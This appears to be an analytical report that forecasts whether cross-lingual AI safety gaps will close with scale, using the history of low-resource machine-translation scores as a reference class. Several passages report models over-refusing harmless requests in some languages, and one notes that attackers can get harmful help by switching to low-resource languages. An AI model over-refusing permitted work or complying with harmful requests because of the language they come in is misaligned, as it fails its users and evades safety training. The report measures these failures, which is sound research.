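# Will scaling close the safety gaps between languages? A forecast from the history of translation quality

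## What would it mean for a safety gap between languages to close?

Large language models work in dozens of languages, but their developers build and test most of the safeguards in English. A model that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English will sometimes help when asked in Swahili or Bengali. The safety gap of a language is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with in that language minus the share it helps with in English. The gaps tend to be widest in languages with little digital text. It is an open question whether they will close without anyone working on them, as developers train larger models on more data and as what a model learns in one language carries over to others.

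Researchers have measured safety gaps for only a few years, too short a time to forecast from the trend. They have scored machine translation in broadly the same way since 2002, and it too began with good systems for a few well-served languages and poor ones for the rest. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two unnamed national languages. One had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Some of the best online translation systems covered the first language, while very few covered the second, and their output was far worse. If languages like the second have since caught up at a measurable pace, that pace is a first guess at how fast safety gaps will close. How good a guess it is depends partly on what counts as a gap and what counts as closing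 it.

### Resource levels and the two stages of training

Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by how much labelled data (datasets people have annotated for some task) and plain text each had, using Wikipedia pages to measure the plain text. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no digital text.

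The usual measure now is a language's share of web text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, takes the shares from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English accounts for 41% of the pages, and Fijian and Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) for about 0.0001% each. *M-GATE* also uses other factors to sort languages into three tiers. Korean and Arabic are in the top tier, although Czech and Indonesian have more web text, because every major AI laboratory does dedicated training and testing in Korean and Arabic. Tagalog, with some 80 million speakers, is in the bottom tier because the Philippine web is mostly in English. The Korean and Arabic placements make it hard to isolate the effect of scale, since part of what looks like the benefit of plentiful text comes from dedicated training and testing.

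"High-resource" and "low-resource" are loose terms. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the "low-resource" label and found little agreement on its definition, which could rest on data, speakers, money, linguistic expertise or software. As a result, there is no agreed point at which a language stops being low-resource. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, calls a language "truly high resource" only if it has at least 50 million sentences paired with a translation, a higher threshold than most definitions would set. Tracking a gap over the years requires fixing the list of languages at the start. Otherwise, languages that improve leave the low-resource group, and the average of those that remain never catches up.

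Developers train a model in two broad stages. In general training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web, and picks up whatever languages the collection contains. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training reinforces the kind they prefer. Such methods need annotated data and human raters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, finds that both are scarce or missing for most languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, writes that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN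 and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

A low-resource language therefore has little text in the general training data and almost none in the safety training data. Scaling, meaning more parameters, data and computation without work aimed at any particular language, can at best fix the shortage of general text. Cross-lingual transfer would have to make up for the missing safety training, so that safety training in English also changed how the model behaves in Hausa, for example.

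### How researchers score a translation

BLEU, the oldest of the standard scores, counts how many short runs of words in the machine's output also occur in a human reference translation. It caps the credit for repeated phrases and penalises output that is too short. There is a historical record to consult because almost every paper on machine translation reported BLEU until recently, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

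BLEU is a crude measure. It gives correct paraphrases low scores, and in languages that build long words out of many parts, exact matches are rare even when the translation is good. A later score, chrF, compares runs of characters instead, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets partial credit. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) relied almost entirely on chrF for this reason, while warning that the writing system affects the score. Neither score is easy for an outsider to interpret. As a rough guide, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) treats a BLEU of 30, or 45 on the variant chrF++, as the point where a translation becomes usable, and supports this with a preliminary human evaluation.

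Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks that developers train on past human ratings to predict the rating a new translation would get. They are unreliable in languages that barely appear in their training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which covers two West African languages, COMET gave its highest score to a small model that came last on every overlap metric, with a BLEU of 0.53 out of 100. Metrics also use different ranges of scores in different languages, as *XQ-MEval* (2026) shows, so two equally good translations can get different scores. That error carries over in full to the translation gap, which is the difference in quality between high-resource and low-resource languages on the same test. Year-to-year changes in the gap are somewhat more reliable than its size, because a bias that stays constant cancels out.

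Researchers check other measures of translation quality against human ratings. At the 2025 WMT, the field's annual translation contest, annotators marked the errors in each translation. For most language pairs, they also scored the translation on a slider marked 0 (broken), 33 (flawed), 66 (good) and 100 (perfect). For two pairs, the score was calculated from the errors, with one point deducted for a minor error and five for a major one. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgement in low-resource languages, where people most need a cheap substitute for human raters.

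Round-trip translation is a way around this. In the M-GATE test, a model translates an English sentence into the target language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other models compare the two English sentences on a five-point scale. The test doesn't need reference translations or judges who read languages such as Dzongkha, and it uses the same 100 sentences for all 29 target languages. On a sample of 300 round trips, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional annotators. The old objection is that a faithful round trip does not prove that the translation into the target language was faithful. In the extreme case, a model that left the sentence in English would get full marks unless someone checked that translation.

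Burkert and colleagues also ran into a ceiling effect, which can affect any score with a maximum. On their first set of sentences, four strong models all averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, so they replaced 22 sentences with harder ones and based their headline results on the 50 hardest. On the easier set, a translation gap was bound to shrink over time because the leading languages had little room left to improve.

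### How researchers score safety

The basic safety test translates a list of harmful requests into several languages, gives every version to the same model and judges the answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with 315 requests in each of ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese, and collected ten answers per request from 61 model configurations. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded each answer from 1 (an unsafe response) to 5 (a safe refusal). Zhang, Patel and colleagues counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe and lower grades as unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the unsafe-response rate, which is used to compute a safety gap. The gap isn't always positive, since 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English.

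On a sample of 300 answers, two human evaluators agreed with the automated verdict of safe or unsafe at least 93% of the time, but this agreement may not hold everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Automated verdicts there differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, even though Japanese has plenty of data. An answer can also be judged safe because the model failed to understand the request.

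A model that refused every request in Javanese would have an unsafe-response rate of zero, but it would be useless to Javanese speakers. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures it in each language with harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones, and counts the refusals that the model makes on safety grounds. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. The test also separately counts off-topic and nonsensical answers, which would be misclassified if the only categories were "refused" and "complied". These answers were more common in the African languages than in English.

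Developers face this trade-off. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in coding tests on cybersecurity, its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. For a safety gap to close meaningfully, the unsafe-response rate in the language has to fall to the English level without a rise in over-refusal.

### Difference, ratio and log-odds

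Write *u* for the unsafe-response rate in some language and *e* for the rate in English, both as fractions. There are three common ways to compare them:

- difference: *u* − *e*
- ratio: *u* / *e*
- log-odds gap: ln[*u* / (1 − *u*)] − ln[*e* / (1 − *e*)]

This report defines the safety gap as the difference between two languages' unsafe-response rates. The choice of measure matters because the three measures need not move together. For example, if a new generation of models cuts the unsafe-response rate from 10% to 1% in English and from 20% to 5% in another language, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, but the other language's rate goes from twice the English rate to five times it.

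| | English | Other language | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 0.81 |
| Newer model | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 1.65 |

The difference between the two languages' rates of harmful answers has shrunk by more than half, while the ratio has grown from 2 to 5. The model is safer than before for speakers of the other language, and their extra risk of a harmful answer compared with English speakers is smaller. But someone seeking a harmful answer now gains a larger relative advantage by switching from English to that language.

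Public health researchers have argued over the same arithmetic for years. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the Black rate went from 64% higher than the White rate to 107% higher. They show that when both rates fall, the ratio falls only if the worse-off group sees the larger proportional drop. In the example above, the English rate dropped by 90% and the other language's rate by 75%, so the ratio rose. The other language's rate would have had to fall to 2% to keep the ratio at 2.

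Ratios don't necessarily grow as things improve. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared rich and poor households in 43 countries. Ratios between the two groups did tend to be higher where the outcome was rarer. Differences tended to be small where the outcome was very rare or nearly universal, partly because two rates that are both below 3% cannot be 10 points apart. But Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had ratios close to 1 despite comparatively low child mortality.

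Houweling and colleagues also show that a ratio depends on whether one counts the good outcome or the bad one. Safety results have the same problem. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The refusal rate is therefore twice as high in high-resource languages, while the rate of non-refusal is 4.6 times as high in low-resource ones. The log-odds gap is 2.2 whichever outcome is counted, with only the sign reversed, and it has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues fit their statistical model on this scale, with English fixed at zero. But log-odds are unstable when rates are close to zero. At one answer per request, a 1% rate on 315 requests is about three unsafe answers, and a fourth would move the gap by 0.3.

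The right measure depends on which risk is at issue. For the risk to an ordinary speaker of the language, the natural measure is the difference in unsafe-response rates, which gives the number of extra harmful answers per hundred such requests. When the risk comes from an attacker, who can pick the language, the relevant measure is the worst-language rate, the highest unsafe-response rate among all the languages a model can use.

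### The half-life of a gap

To compare the speed of two catch-ups one needs a single number for each. If a gap *G* keeps shrinking at a constant proportional rate, its half-life *h* is the time it takes to halve, and after *t* years

*G*(*t*) = *G*(0) × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), which gives *h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln[*G*(0) / *G*(*t*)].

Suppose the two models in the table came out two years apart. The difference fell from 10 points to 4, so its half-life is 2 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about a year and a half. At that rate, going from 4 points to 1 would take two more half-lives, or another three years. But the ratio of the same percentages moved the other way. Its excess over 1 grew from 1 to 4, doubling every year. A half-life is therefore meaningless without its scale, and comparing a half-life in BLEU points with one in unsafe-response rates assumes that the two scales behave alike. Two measurements will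 also fit the formula whatever the true path was, so testing whether the rate is constant requires at least a third.

A gap that keeps halving never reaches zero, so "closed" needs a threshold, which could be based on how small a gap the test can detect. With 315 requests per language and rates of 5% and 1%, sampling error alone gives the difference a margin of roughly two and a half points either way, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. A test of that size can detect a gap of 4 points but can't distinguish a gap of 1 point from none.

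### Forecasting from similar cases

Using the history of translation to predict the future of safety is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases and sets aside its own particulars, at least at first. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

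The method is to choose a class of past cases, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new case within it. Flyvbjerg says the class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for the cases to be comparable. He concedes that choosing the class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies like the one considered here.

There is no formula for choosing a reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every major interpretation of probability faces this problem, because one can classify the same event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. The safety gap in Swahili belongs equally with the translation gap in Swahili, with other behaviours that developers teach mainly in English, and with the record of how fast companies fix known software faults.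 Each grouping would suggest a different speed for closing the gap. Statistical tools can reduce the problem when one makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, but they do not settle it for a single case.

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) warns that forecasters who pick similar cases by judgement tend to pick the ones that come easily to mind. Translation may be such a case, since much of its appeal is that people recorded its quality scores. There are also fewer cases than there seem to be. One can treat each language as a case with its own half-life, but thirty languages inside one model improve together when the model does, so they are closer to one observation than to thirty.

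The translation record includes only languages for which someone built a test, and usually a translation system too. Most of the 2,191 languages in the bottom class had neither. Kahneman's expert was useful because he remembered the teams that gave up as well as those that finished, but a half-life calculated from this record describes only the languages that were already making progress.

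## How fast did low-resource translation improve before large language models?

The evidence on the translation gap from 2016 to 2022 comes from before-and-after comparisons by different teams using different tests. Nobody tracked the gap on a single test over the whole period, and only some of the comparisons give separate figures for low-resource languages. The ones with separate figures mostly show these languages catching up in bursts, but a change of method set them back at the start of the period.

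### The switch to neural translation

Until about 2016, the leading systems were statistical. They collected matching phrases from translated texts, counted how often each pairing occurred, and assembled the most likely combination for a new sentence. Neural systems replaced the counts with a network that processes the whole sentence and then generates the translation piece by piece. Google Translate introduced its neural model in 2016, and other large users of machine translation adopted neural systems around the same time.

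Neural translation needed far more data than the older statistical method. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system to translate from English into Spanish. They started with 385.7 million words of translated text and repeatedly halved it to 1/1024 of that amount, under 400,000 words. With the smallest amount, the statistical system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural system 1.6. Trained on so little text, the neural system turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 24.1 million words, it led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the data by 31.1 to 28.4.

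Going from the least data to the most therefore raised the statistical system's score by 12 points and the neural system's by 29.5. Each doubling of the data had added roughly the same amount to a statistical system's score, about 1.2 points on average here, so a language with a thousandth of the text scored moderately and predictably lower. A neural system with so little text did not work at all. Because Spanish is a high-resource language, Koehn and Knowles simulated scarcity by discarding data. This isolates the effect of quantity but leaves out the other problems of low-resource languages, such as noisy texts or texts on a narrow range of subjects. They do mention reports of poor neural results under real scarcity, in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA.

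According to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), 24.1 million words is about a million sentence pairs, and language pairs with fewer than a million are usually considered low-resource.

Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that much of the deficit came from training on small datasets with settings meant for large ones. They cut a set of 159,000 sentence pairs from German and English TED talks down to 5,000 pairs, or 100,000 English words. On the small set, a neural system with the usual settings scored 0.0 and a statistical one scored 15.9. General improvements to the network raised the neural score to 7.2. Reducing the vocabulary of word pieces from 14,000 to 2,000, so that each piece occurred often enough to learn, raised it to 12.1. Hiding whole words at random during training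 gave the largest of the remaining gains, and the final score was 16.6. With the same settings, the neural system also beat the statistical one on a Korean–English set of about 90,000 pairs, by 10.4 to 6.6.

These gains required no extra data. The low-resource scores of 2017 were poor partly because researchers had tuned neural systems for languages with plenty of text. Tuning for small datasets also raised the neural score on the full German set, from 25.7 to 32.8. The gap between the full set and the small one shrank from 25.7 points to 16.2, but was still wider than the statistical system's 10.7. So even after tuning, the switch to neural translation had raised quality for everyone but left languages with little text further behind.

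### One model for many languages

A neural system originally handled one language pair in one direction. Google supported over 100 languages and would have needed more than 200 models just to translate to and from English. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, showed that a single model could serve many pairs. They mixed the training sentences of all the pairs and started each input with a marker for the target language, such as Spanish. The languages shared everything else, including the network's parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces. A language with little training data can then benefit from related languages, as Yiddish does from German and Dutch.

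Languages that share a model also compete for its limited capacity and for a share of the training. Johnson and colleagues tested this by training a model to translate English into German and French, with more data for French. When they repeated German sentences until the two languages had equal shares, German scored 0.3 BLEU points higher than in a model of its own and French scored 2.1 lower. With the data left in its natural proportions, German lost 2.1 points and French lost 0.8. When twelve language pairs shared one model, their BLEU scores fell by 5.6% on average, or by 2.5% in a model two and a half times the size. Johnson and colleagues write that low-resource pairs improve significantly in such a mixture, but all twelve pairs joined English to large languages such as Japanese and Portuguese, so the experiment could not measure that improvement.

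*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Aharoni, Johnson and Firat, 2019) extended the method to 102 languages, capping the data at a million examples per direction. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) removed the cap and used 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, with almost 2 billion for the largest of 102 languages and tens of thousands for the smallest. It tested every language on the same sentences and reported BLEU separately for the 25 languages with the most data, the middle 52 and the 25 with the least.

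| | 25 largest | Middle 52 | 25 smallest | Gap, largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | |
| A separate model per language | 37.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 | 16.0 |
| One model, both directions | 33.9 | 30.3 | 27.0 | 6.9 |
| One model, into English only | 36.6 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 6.0 |
| **From English** | | | | |
| A separate model per language | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| One model, both directions | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
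| One model, from English only | 28.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 15.8 |

The gap between the largest and smallest languages fell by more than half for translation into English. When one model translated in both directions, about two-fifths of the narrowing came from the largest languages getting worse. The model that only translated into English did better, with the smallest languages gaining 9 points and the largest losing 1.

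The gap barely changed for translation from English. Arivazhagan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to how much practice the languages share. When a model translates 102 languages into English, every sentence pair gives it practice in writing English. When it translates from English, each language is a separate writing task, and practice in French does little for Yoruba. The modest gain also depended on showing the model the languages with little data more often than in proportion to their data. Without this extra exposure, the 25 languages with the least data scored 6.2, about half of what separate models had achieved.

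Small languages gained at the expense of large ones as long as the model stayed the same size. In October 2019 Google enlarged the model. *Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation* (Bapna and Firat, 2019) reports that a version with 6 billion parameters raised quality by an average of 5 BLEU points across all the languages. Large and small languages improved together. How far size can keep offsetting the competition between languages is a question for scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data.

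### Back-translation and Google's gains in 2020

Low-resource languages usually have more untranslated text than translated text, and back-translation turns the untranslated text into training pairs. Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Swahili and has few translated sentences but plenty of Swahili news. One sentence reads *Mvua ilinyesha usiku kucha*, "It rained all night". A mediocre Swahili-to-English system translates it as "Rain it fell night all". The developer adds this pair to the training data for the English-to-Swahili model, with the bad English as the input and the original Swahili as the correct answer. Some of the English inputs are odd, but the model learns to produce Swahili from sentences written by people.

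Caswell and Liang (2020) write in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that the technique especially helps fluency, where low-resource systems are weak. But it needs a passable system to start from, and a model that trains on its own output can amplify its mistakes. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* gives the example of Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland. Its web text contained a little Danish, and the contamination grew with each round of training. After the developers discarded synthetic sentences that were in the wrong language or failed a round-trip translation check, the chrF score from English into Kalaallisut rose from 27.8 to 35.8.

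In June 2020 Google reported how much these methods had improved its public translation service, which then covered 108 languages. Caswell and Liang report an average gain of 5 BLEU points over the previous models, and 7 points for the 50 languages with the least data. VentureBeat's *How Google is using emerging AI techniques to improve language translation quality* dates the improvement to the year from May 2019 to May 2020. If 50 of the 108 languages gained 7 points and the overall average was 5, the other languages gained a little over 3 on average, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by between 3 and 4 points in a year.

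Human evaluators confirmed the gains by comparing old and new translations side by side. The causes are harder to separate because Google also changed the network's design, collected cleaner web data and trained the models to rely less on noisy examples. Caswell and Liang say that back-translation and the shared model particularly helped low-resource languages, but that performance in languages such as Yoruba and Malayalam still "leaves much to be desired".

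### FLORES and *No Language Left Behind*

Google measured its progress on its own test sentences. Outside researchers had little test data until the FLORES sets gave them a common test. The first, in 2019, paired English with Khmer, Nepali, Pashto and Sinhala. Later versions covered 101 languages and then 204. They used professional translations of the same sentences from Wikipedia and its sister projects, so scores in different languages, such as Sinhala and French, were at least based on the same content.

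Meta built the 204-language version for its own translation project. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for 202 languages with 54.5 billion parameters. The team searched the web for sentences in different languages that meant the same thing, added back-translated text, and ended up with 18 billion training pairs. The model averaged 24.0 on the 101-language test, 44% higher than the best earlier system's 16.7. The score is a version of BLEU that uses one tool to split all languages into word pieces. The average covers some 10,000 combinations of languages, nearly all of them without English on either side, and doesn't separate high-resource from low-resource languages.

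There is some indirect evidence on the gap. On the original FLORES test, the model's BLEU scores into English were well above the best results that other teams had published in 2020:

| Into English from | Best published result, 2020 | *No Language Left Behind*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Nepali | 14.5 | 29.3 |
| Pashto | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| Sinhala | 13.7 | 23.7 |

On the news tests from the WMT contests, by contrast, the same model fell short of the best published results for French, Finnish and German (from German into English, it scored 37.7 against a best of 42.6). It had improved on the best earlier systems for low-resource languages but not for these large ones, so the gap in quality between the best systems for each group very probably narrowed. The comparison is rough because the systems had different training data.

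Progress was also uneven among low-resource languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues compare their model with a version of the 2020 model M2M-100 that other researchers had adapted to African news. The score for translating English into Hausa rose from 4.0 to 33.6, but the score for translating English into Yoruba rose only from 13.4 to 13.8.

Across all 202 languages, Meta's model still scored 13.0 chrF++ points higher for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones when translating from English, and 9.0 points higher when translating into English. Google Translate's results were similar. On the 102 low-resource directions that both systems covered, Meta's model scored 3.3 points higher than Google Translate into English and 2.1 points lower from English.

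### A thousand languages

Meta's model still needed translated sentences for most of its languages. Google's thousand-language project, published two months earlier, used them for only about a hundred. The team collected plain text in over 1,000 languages, with a median of 43,000 sentences per language, whereas older methods often required hundreds of thousands of translated pairs. It then trained one model both to translate the 112 languages that had translated text and to fill in missing passages in all the languages. The model learned to translate through the first task and learned the other languages through the second.

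Adding languages to the model improved translation for almost all the test languages it already covered. When the team went from about 200 languages to 1,000, average scores on its test languages rose by 2.5 chrF points for translation into English and 5.3 for translation from English, though part of that rise came from languages that were new to the model. The team had expected more competition between languages, and suggests that they competed less because each added language was likely to have a close relative in the model. Quechua, K'iche' and other Native American languages, which had few relatives there, gained least.

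The project also published FLORES scores for seven languages, including Assamese, Oromo and Lingala, alongside earlier scores for M2M-100. On the word-piece version of BLEU, their average rose from 0.8 to 21.7 for translation from English, and from 4.7 to 31.2 for translation into English. These are the steepest gains in the record, and they came in languages that started with very low scores. Fulfulde, a West African language, was the exception, rising only from 0.7 to 2.5.

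Such scores can overstate translation quality. The model often confused words that occur in similar contexts, so it translated a Fulfulde sentence about a lion being stronger than a tiger as one about a rabbit and a squirrel. Translations into Nigerian Pidgin scored very well because the language shares many letter sequences with English, yet human raters judged 20% of them to be nonsense or in the wrong language. The team prepared 30 languages for Google Translate and judged 24 of them good enough to launch.

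### Why the scores do not form one curve

We can't plot all these results against time to estimate a half-life, because BLEU scores depend too much on the test set. Arivazhagan and colleagues note that, for the same pair of languages, BLEU can differ by 3 to 5 points between the development and test sets of one WMT contest. Google's translation gap narrowed by about that much in a year.

Changes of metric cause worse problems. In the thousand-language project, BLEU and chrF gave such different results that the team devised a crude conversion, used only to flag languages where the two disagreed. The converted chrF score was close to the BLEU score for Krio and Ilocano, four times as high for Oromo and Luganda, and less than half the BLEU score for Tigrinya. Even comparisons within one metric can mislead. From English into Khmer, Meta's model scored 0.4 BLEU, compared with 5.9 for an older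 system, but its chrF++ score was 27.4, far too high for gibberish. Khmer is normally written without spaces between words, so the low BLEU score probably reflects how the software split the text more than the quality of the translation.

These results show the direction and size of each change on its own test, but most don't measure change over time. Arivazhagan and colleagues' table, for example, compares two designs trained on the same data in the same year. Only Google's 2020 figures give both a period and a split by resource level. Calculating a half-life from them also requires a starting gap, and the nearest available is the 16 to 18 points between the largest and smallest languages in Google's separate models of 2019. A narrowing of 3.7 points from that gap in one year implies a half-life of two and a half to three years.

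I would not rely on that number, because its starting gap comes from another test and from groups that are further apart than Google's two halves. A smaller starting gap would make the half-life shorter. The choice of period matters more. The models Google replaced in 2020 used the design it had introduced in 2016, and Caswell and Liang say the new gain was comparable to the gain from that earlier switch. If the gap did not change between the two upgrades, the same 3.7-point change took four years, and the half-life is more than ten years.

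### The languages that never entered the averages

Caswell and Bapna (2022) write in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* that existing translation services cover around 100 languages, just over 1% of those in active use, and that these are overwhelmingly European. Before the 2022 expansion, Google Translate offered Frisian, Maltese, Icelandic and Corsican, each with under a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, with about 51 million, or Oromo, with about 24 million.

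Average quality scores leave out languages that have no translation system instead of counting them as zero, so adding those languages later lowers the average. Translating from English, Meta's model averaged 50.7 chrF++ points on the languages in the 101-language test, 39.9 on those that the larger test added, and 45.3 overall. Moving from the smaller test to the larger one would therefore lower the headline average by more than 5 points without any translation getting worse.

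A fixed list of languages avoids that error, but the languages on it will probably improve faster than the rest. Google's thousand-language model gives some idea of how well the rest can be translated. The team scored it by round-trip translation and counted a language's score only if at least 10% of the intermediate translations were recognisably in the right language. Only 630 languages met that threshold, and 268 of them reached what the team tentatively called "hopeful quality".

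*Omnilingual MT* (2026) finds that the main high-quality test sets still cover only 200 to 300 of the world's 7,000 languages.

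## How fast has low-resource translation improved since 2023?

In 2023, general-purpose language models translated worse than dedicated translation systems, and they lagged furthest in low-resource languages. *ChatGPT MT* (Robinson et al., 2023) compared ChatGPT with dedicated systems on the 204-language FLORES test. ChatGPT did worse in 84.1% of the languages. It beat Meta's *No Language Left Behind* model in 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones.

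The best general models have since overtaken at least the smaller versions of Meta's model. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) had several systems translate 960 English passages into 54 languages and regional varieties, and scored the results with MetricX-24, a learned metric that runs from 0 (best) to 25.

| System | Average error score |
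|---|---|
| Human translators, before revision | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.6 |
| *No Language Left Behind*, 3.3 billion parameters | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.3 |
| *No Language Left Behind*, 600 million parameters | 8.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 10.5 |

Gemma 4 E4B is small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and it made fewer errors than Meta's 3.3-billion-parameter model. But Olmo 3, a much larger general model, did worse than both versions of Meta's model. The comparison somewhat favours the general models, since they were given the whole document and Meta's largest version was not tested. The scoring also favours the human translation, because the reference was a revised version of it, and the revisers left more than half of the passages unchanged.

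Most of the 54 languages are national languages of Europe and Asia with plenty of text. The results therefore show that general models caught up with an older kind of system, but they don't show how far low-resource languages caught up with high-resource ones.

### Fifty-three models on one test

The best evidence on the translation gap itself comes from M-GATE, a round-trip test that Burkert and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested 53 models from 13 developers, released between May 2024 and June 2026. They used the same sentences and judges for every model, which avoids the changes in test and metric that make earlier results hard to compare. The scores here are for the 50 hardest sentences, with the judges' five-point ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

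Over the period, the trend rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages. On the judges' original scale, 0.33 is about 2.3 out of 5, where a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. A score of 0.51 is about 3, where the core of the meaning survives but something important is lost. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages, or 4 out of 5, where most of the meaning survives with some loss of detail.

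Translation quality still depends heavily on how much text a language has. Burkert and colleagues averaged each language's score over all the models and found a correlation of 0.86 between that average and the logarithm of the language's share of web pages. Portuguese averaged 0.89 and German 0.88, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani averaged about 0.3. The correlation was almost the same within the Indo-European family (0.86) and outside it (0.84), so resemblance to English or its relatives doesn't fully explain the relationship.

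Maltese is the main exception. It accounts for about 0.003% of web pages, the same as Kinyarwanda, yet it averaged 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from carefully prepared translated text and sustained institutional investment because it is an official language of the European Union. Web share is a good guide to which languages do badly, but a language can do much better than expected from its share if someone produces the right data.

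### How long the gap takes to halve

The gap between the two trends fell from 0.49 to 0.34 in about 2.1 years. Putting these numbers into the half-life formula gives

*h* = 2.1 × ln 2 / ln(0.49 / 0.34) ≈ 4.0 years.

In log-odds, the gap fell from 2.22 to 1.69, which gives a half-life of 5.3 years. The half-life is longer in log-odds because they give more weight to progress near the top of the scale. This weighting partly corrects for the ceiling on high scores. In high-resource languages, for example, the rise from 0.82 to 0.85 removed a sixth of the remaining shortfall.

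Both figures are imprecise because M-GATE includes few models from before 2025, which leaves the start of the trend uncertain. The half-life on the ordinary scale would be about three years if the low-resource trend had started at 0.28, and nearly six if it had started at 0.38.

The best models have narrowed the gap faster than the average one. The earliest model in the set is OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the highest scorer is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026. M-GATE tested GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering. GPT-4o's published scores average 0.83 in high-resource languages and 0.38 in low-resource ones. GPT-5.5's average 0.87 and 0.63 without reasoning, and 0.89 and 0.74 with high reasoning effort.

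| Comparison | Gap at start | Gap at end | Half-life, ordinary scale | Half-life, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend across 53 models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 4.0 years | 5.3 years |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 0.45 | 0.23 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Average start, best end | 0.49 | 0.11 | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

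The comparison in the last row overstates the improvement. Burkert and colleagues compare the best recent models, which score 0.74, with the average of the earliest models, which is 0.33. This suggests a gain of 0.41, but the trend rose by only 0.18. The other 0.23 is the difference between the best and the average model in 2026, not improvement over time. Comparing the best low-resource score with the average high-resource score of 0.85 is even more misleading, because it produces a gap of 0.11 that no model has.

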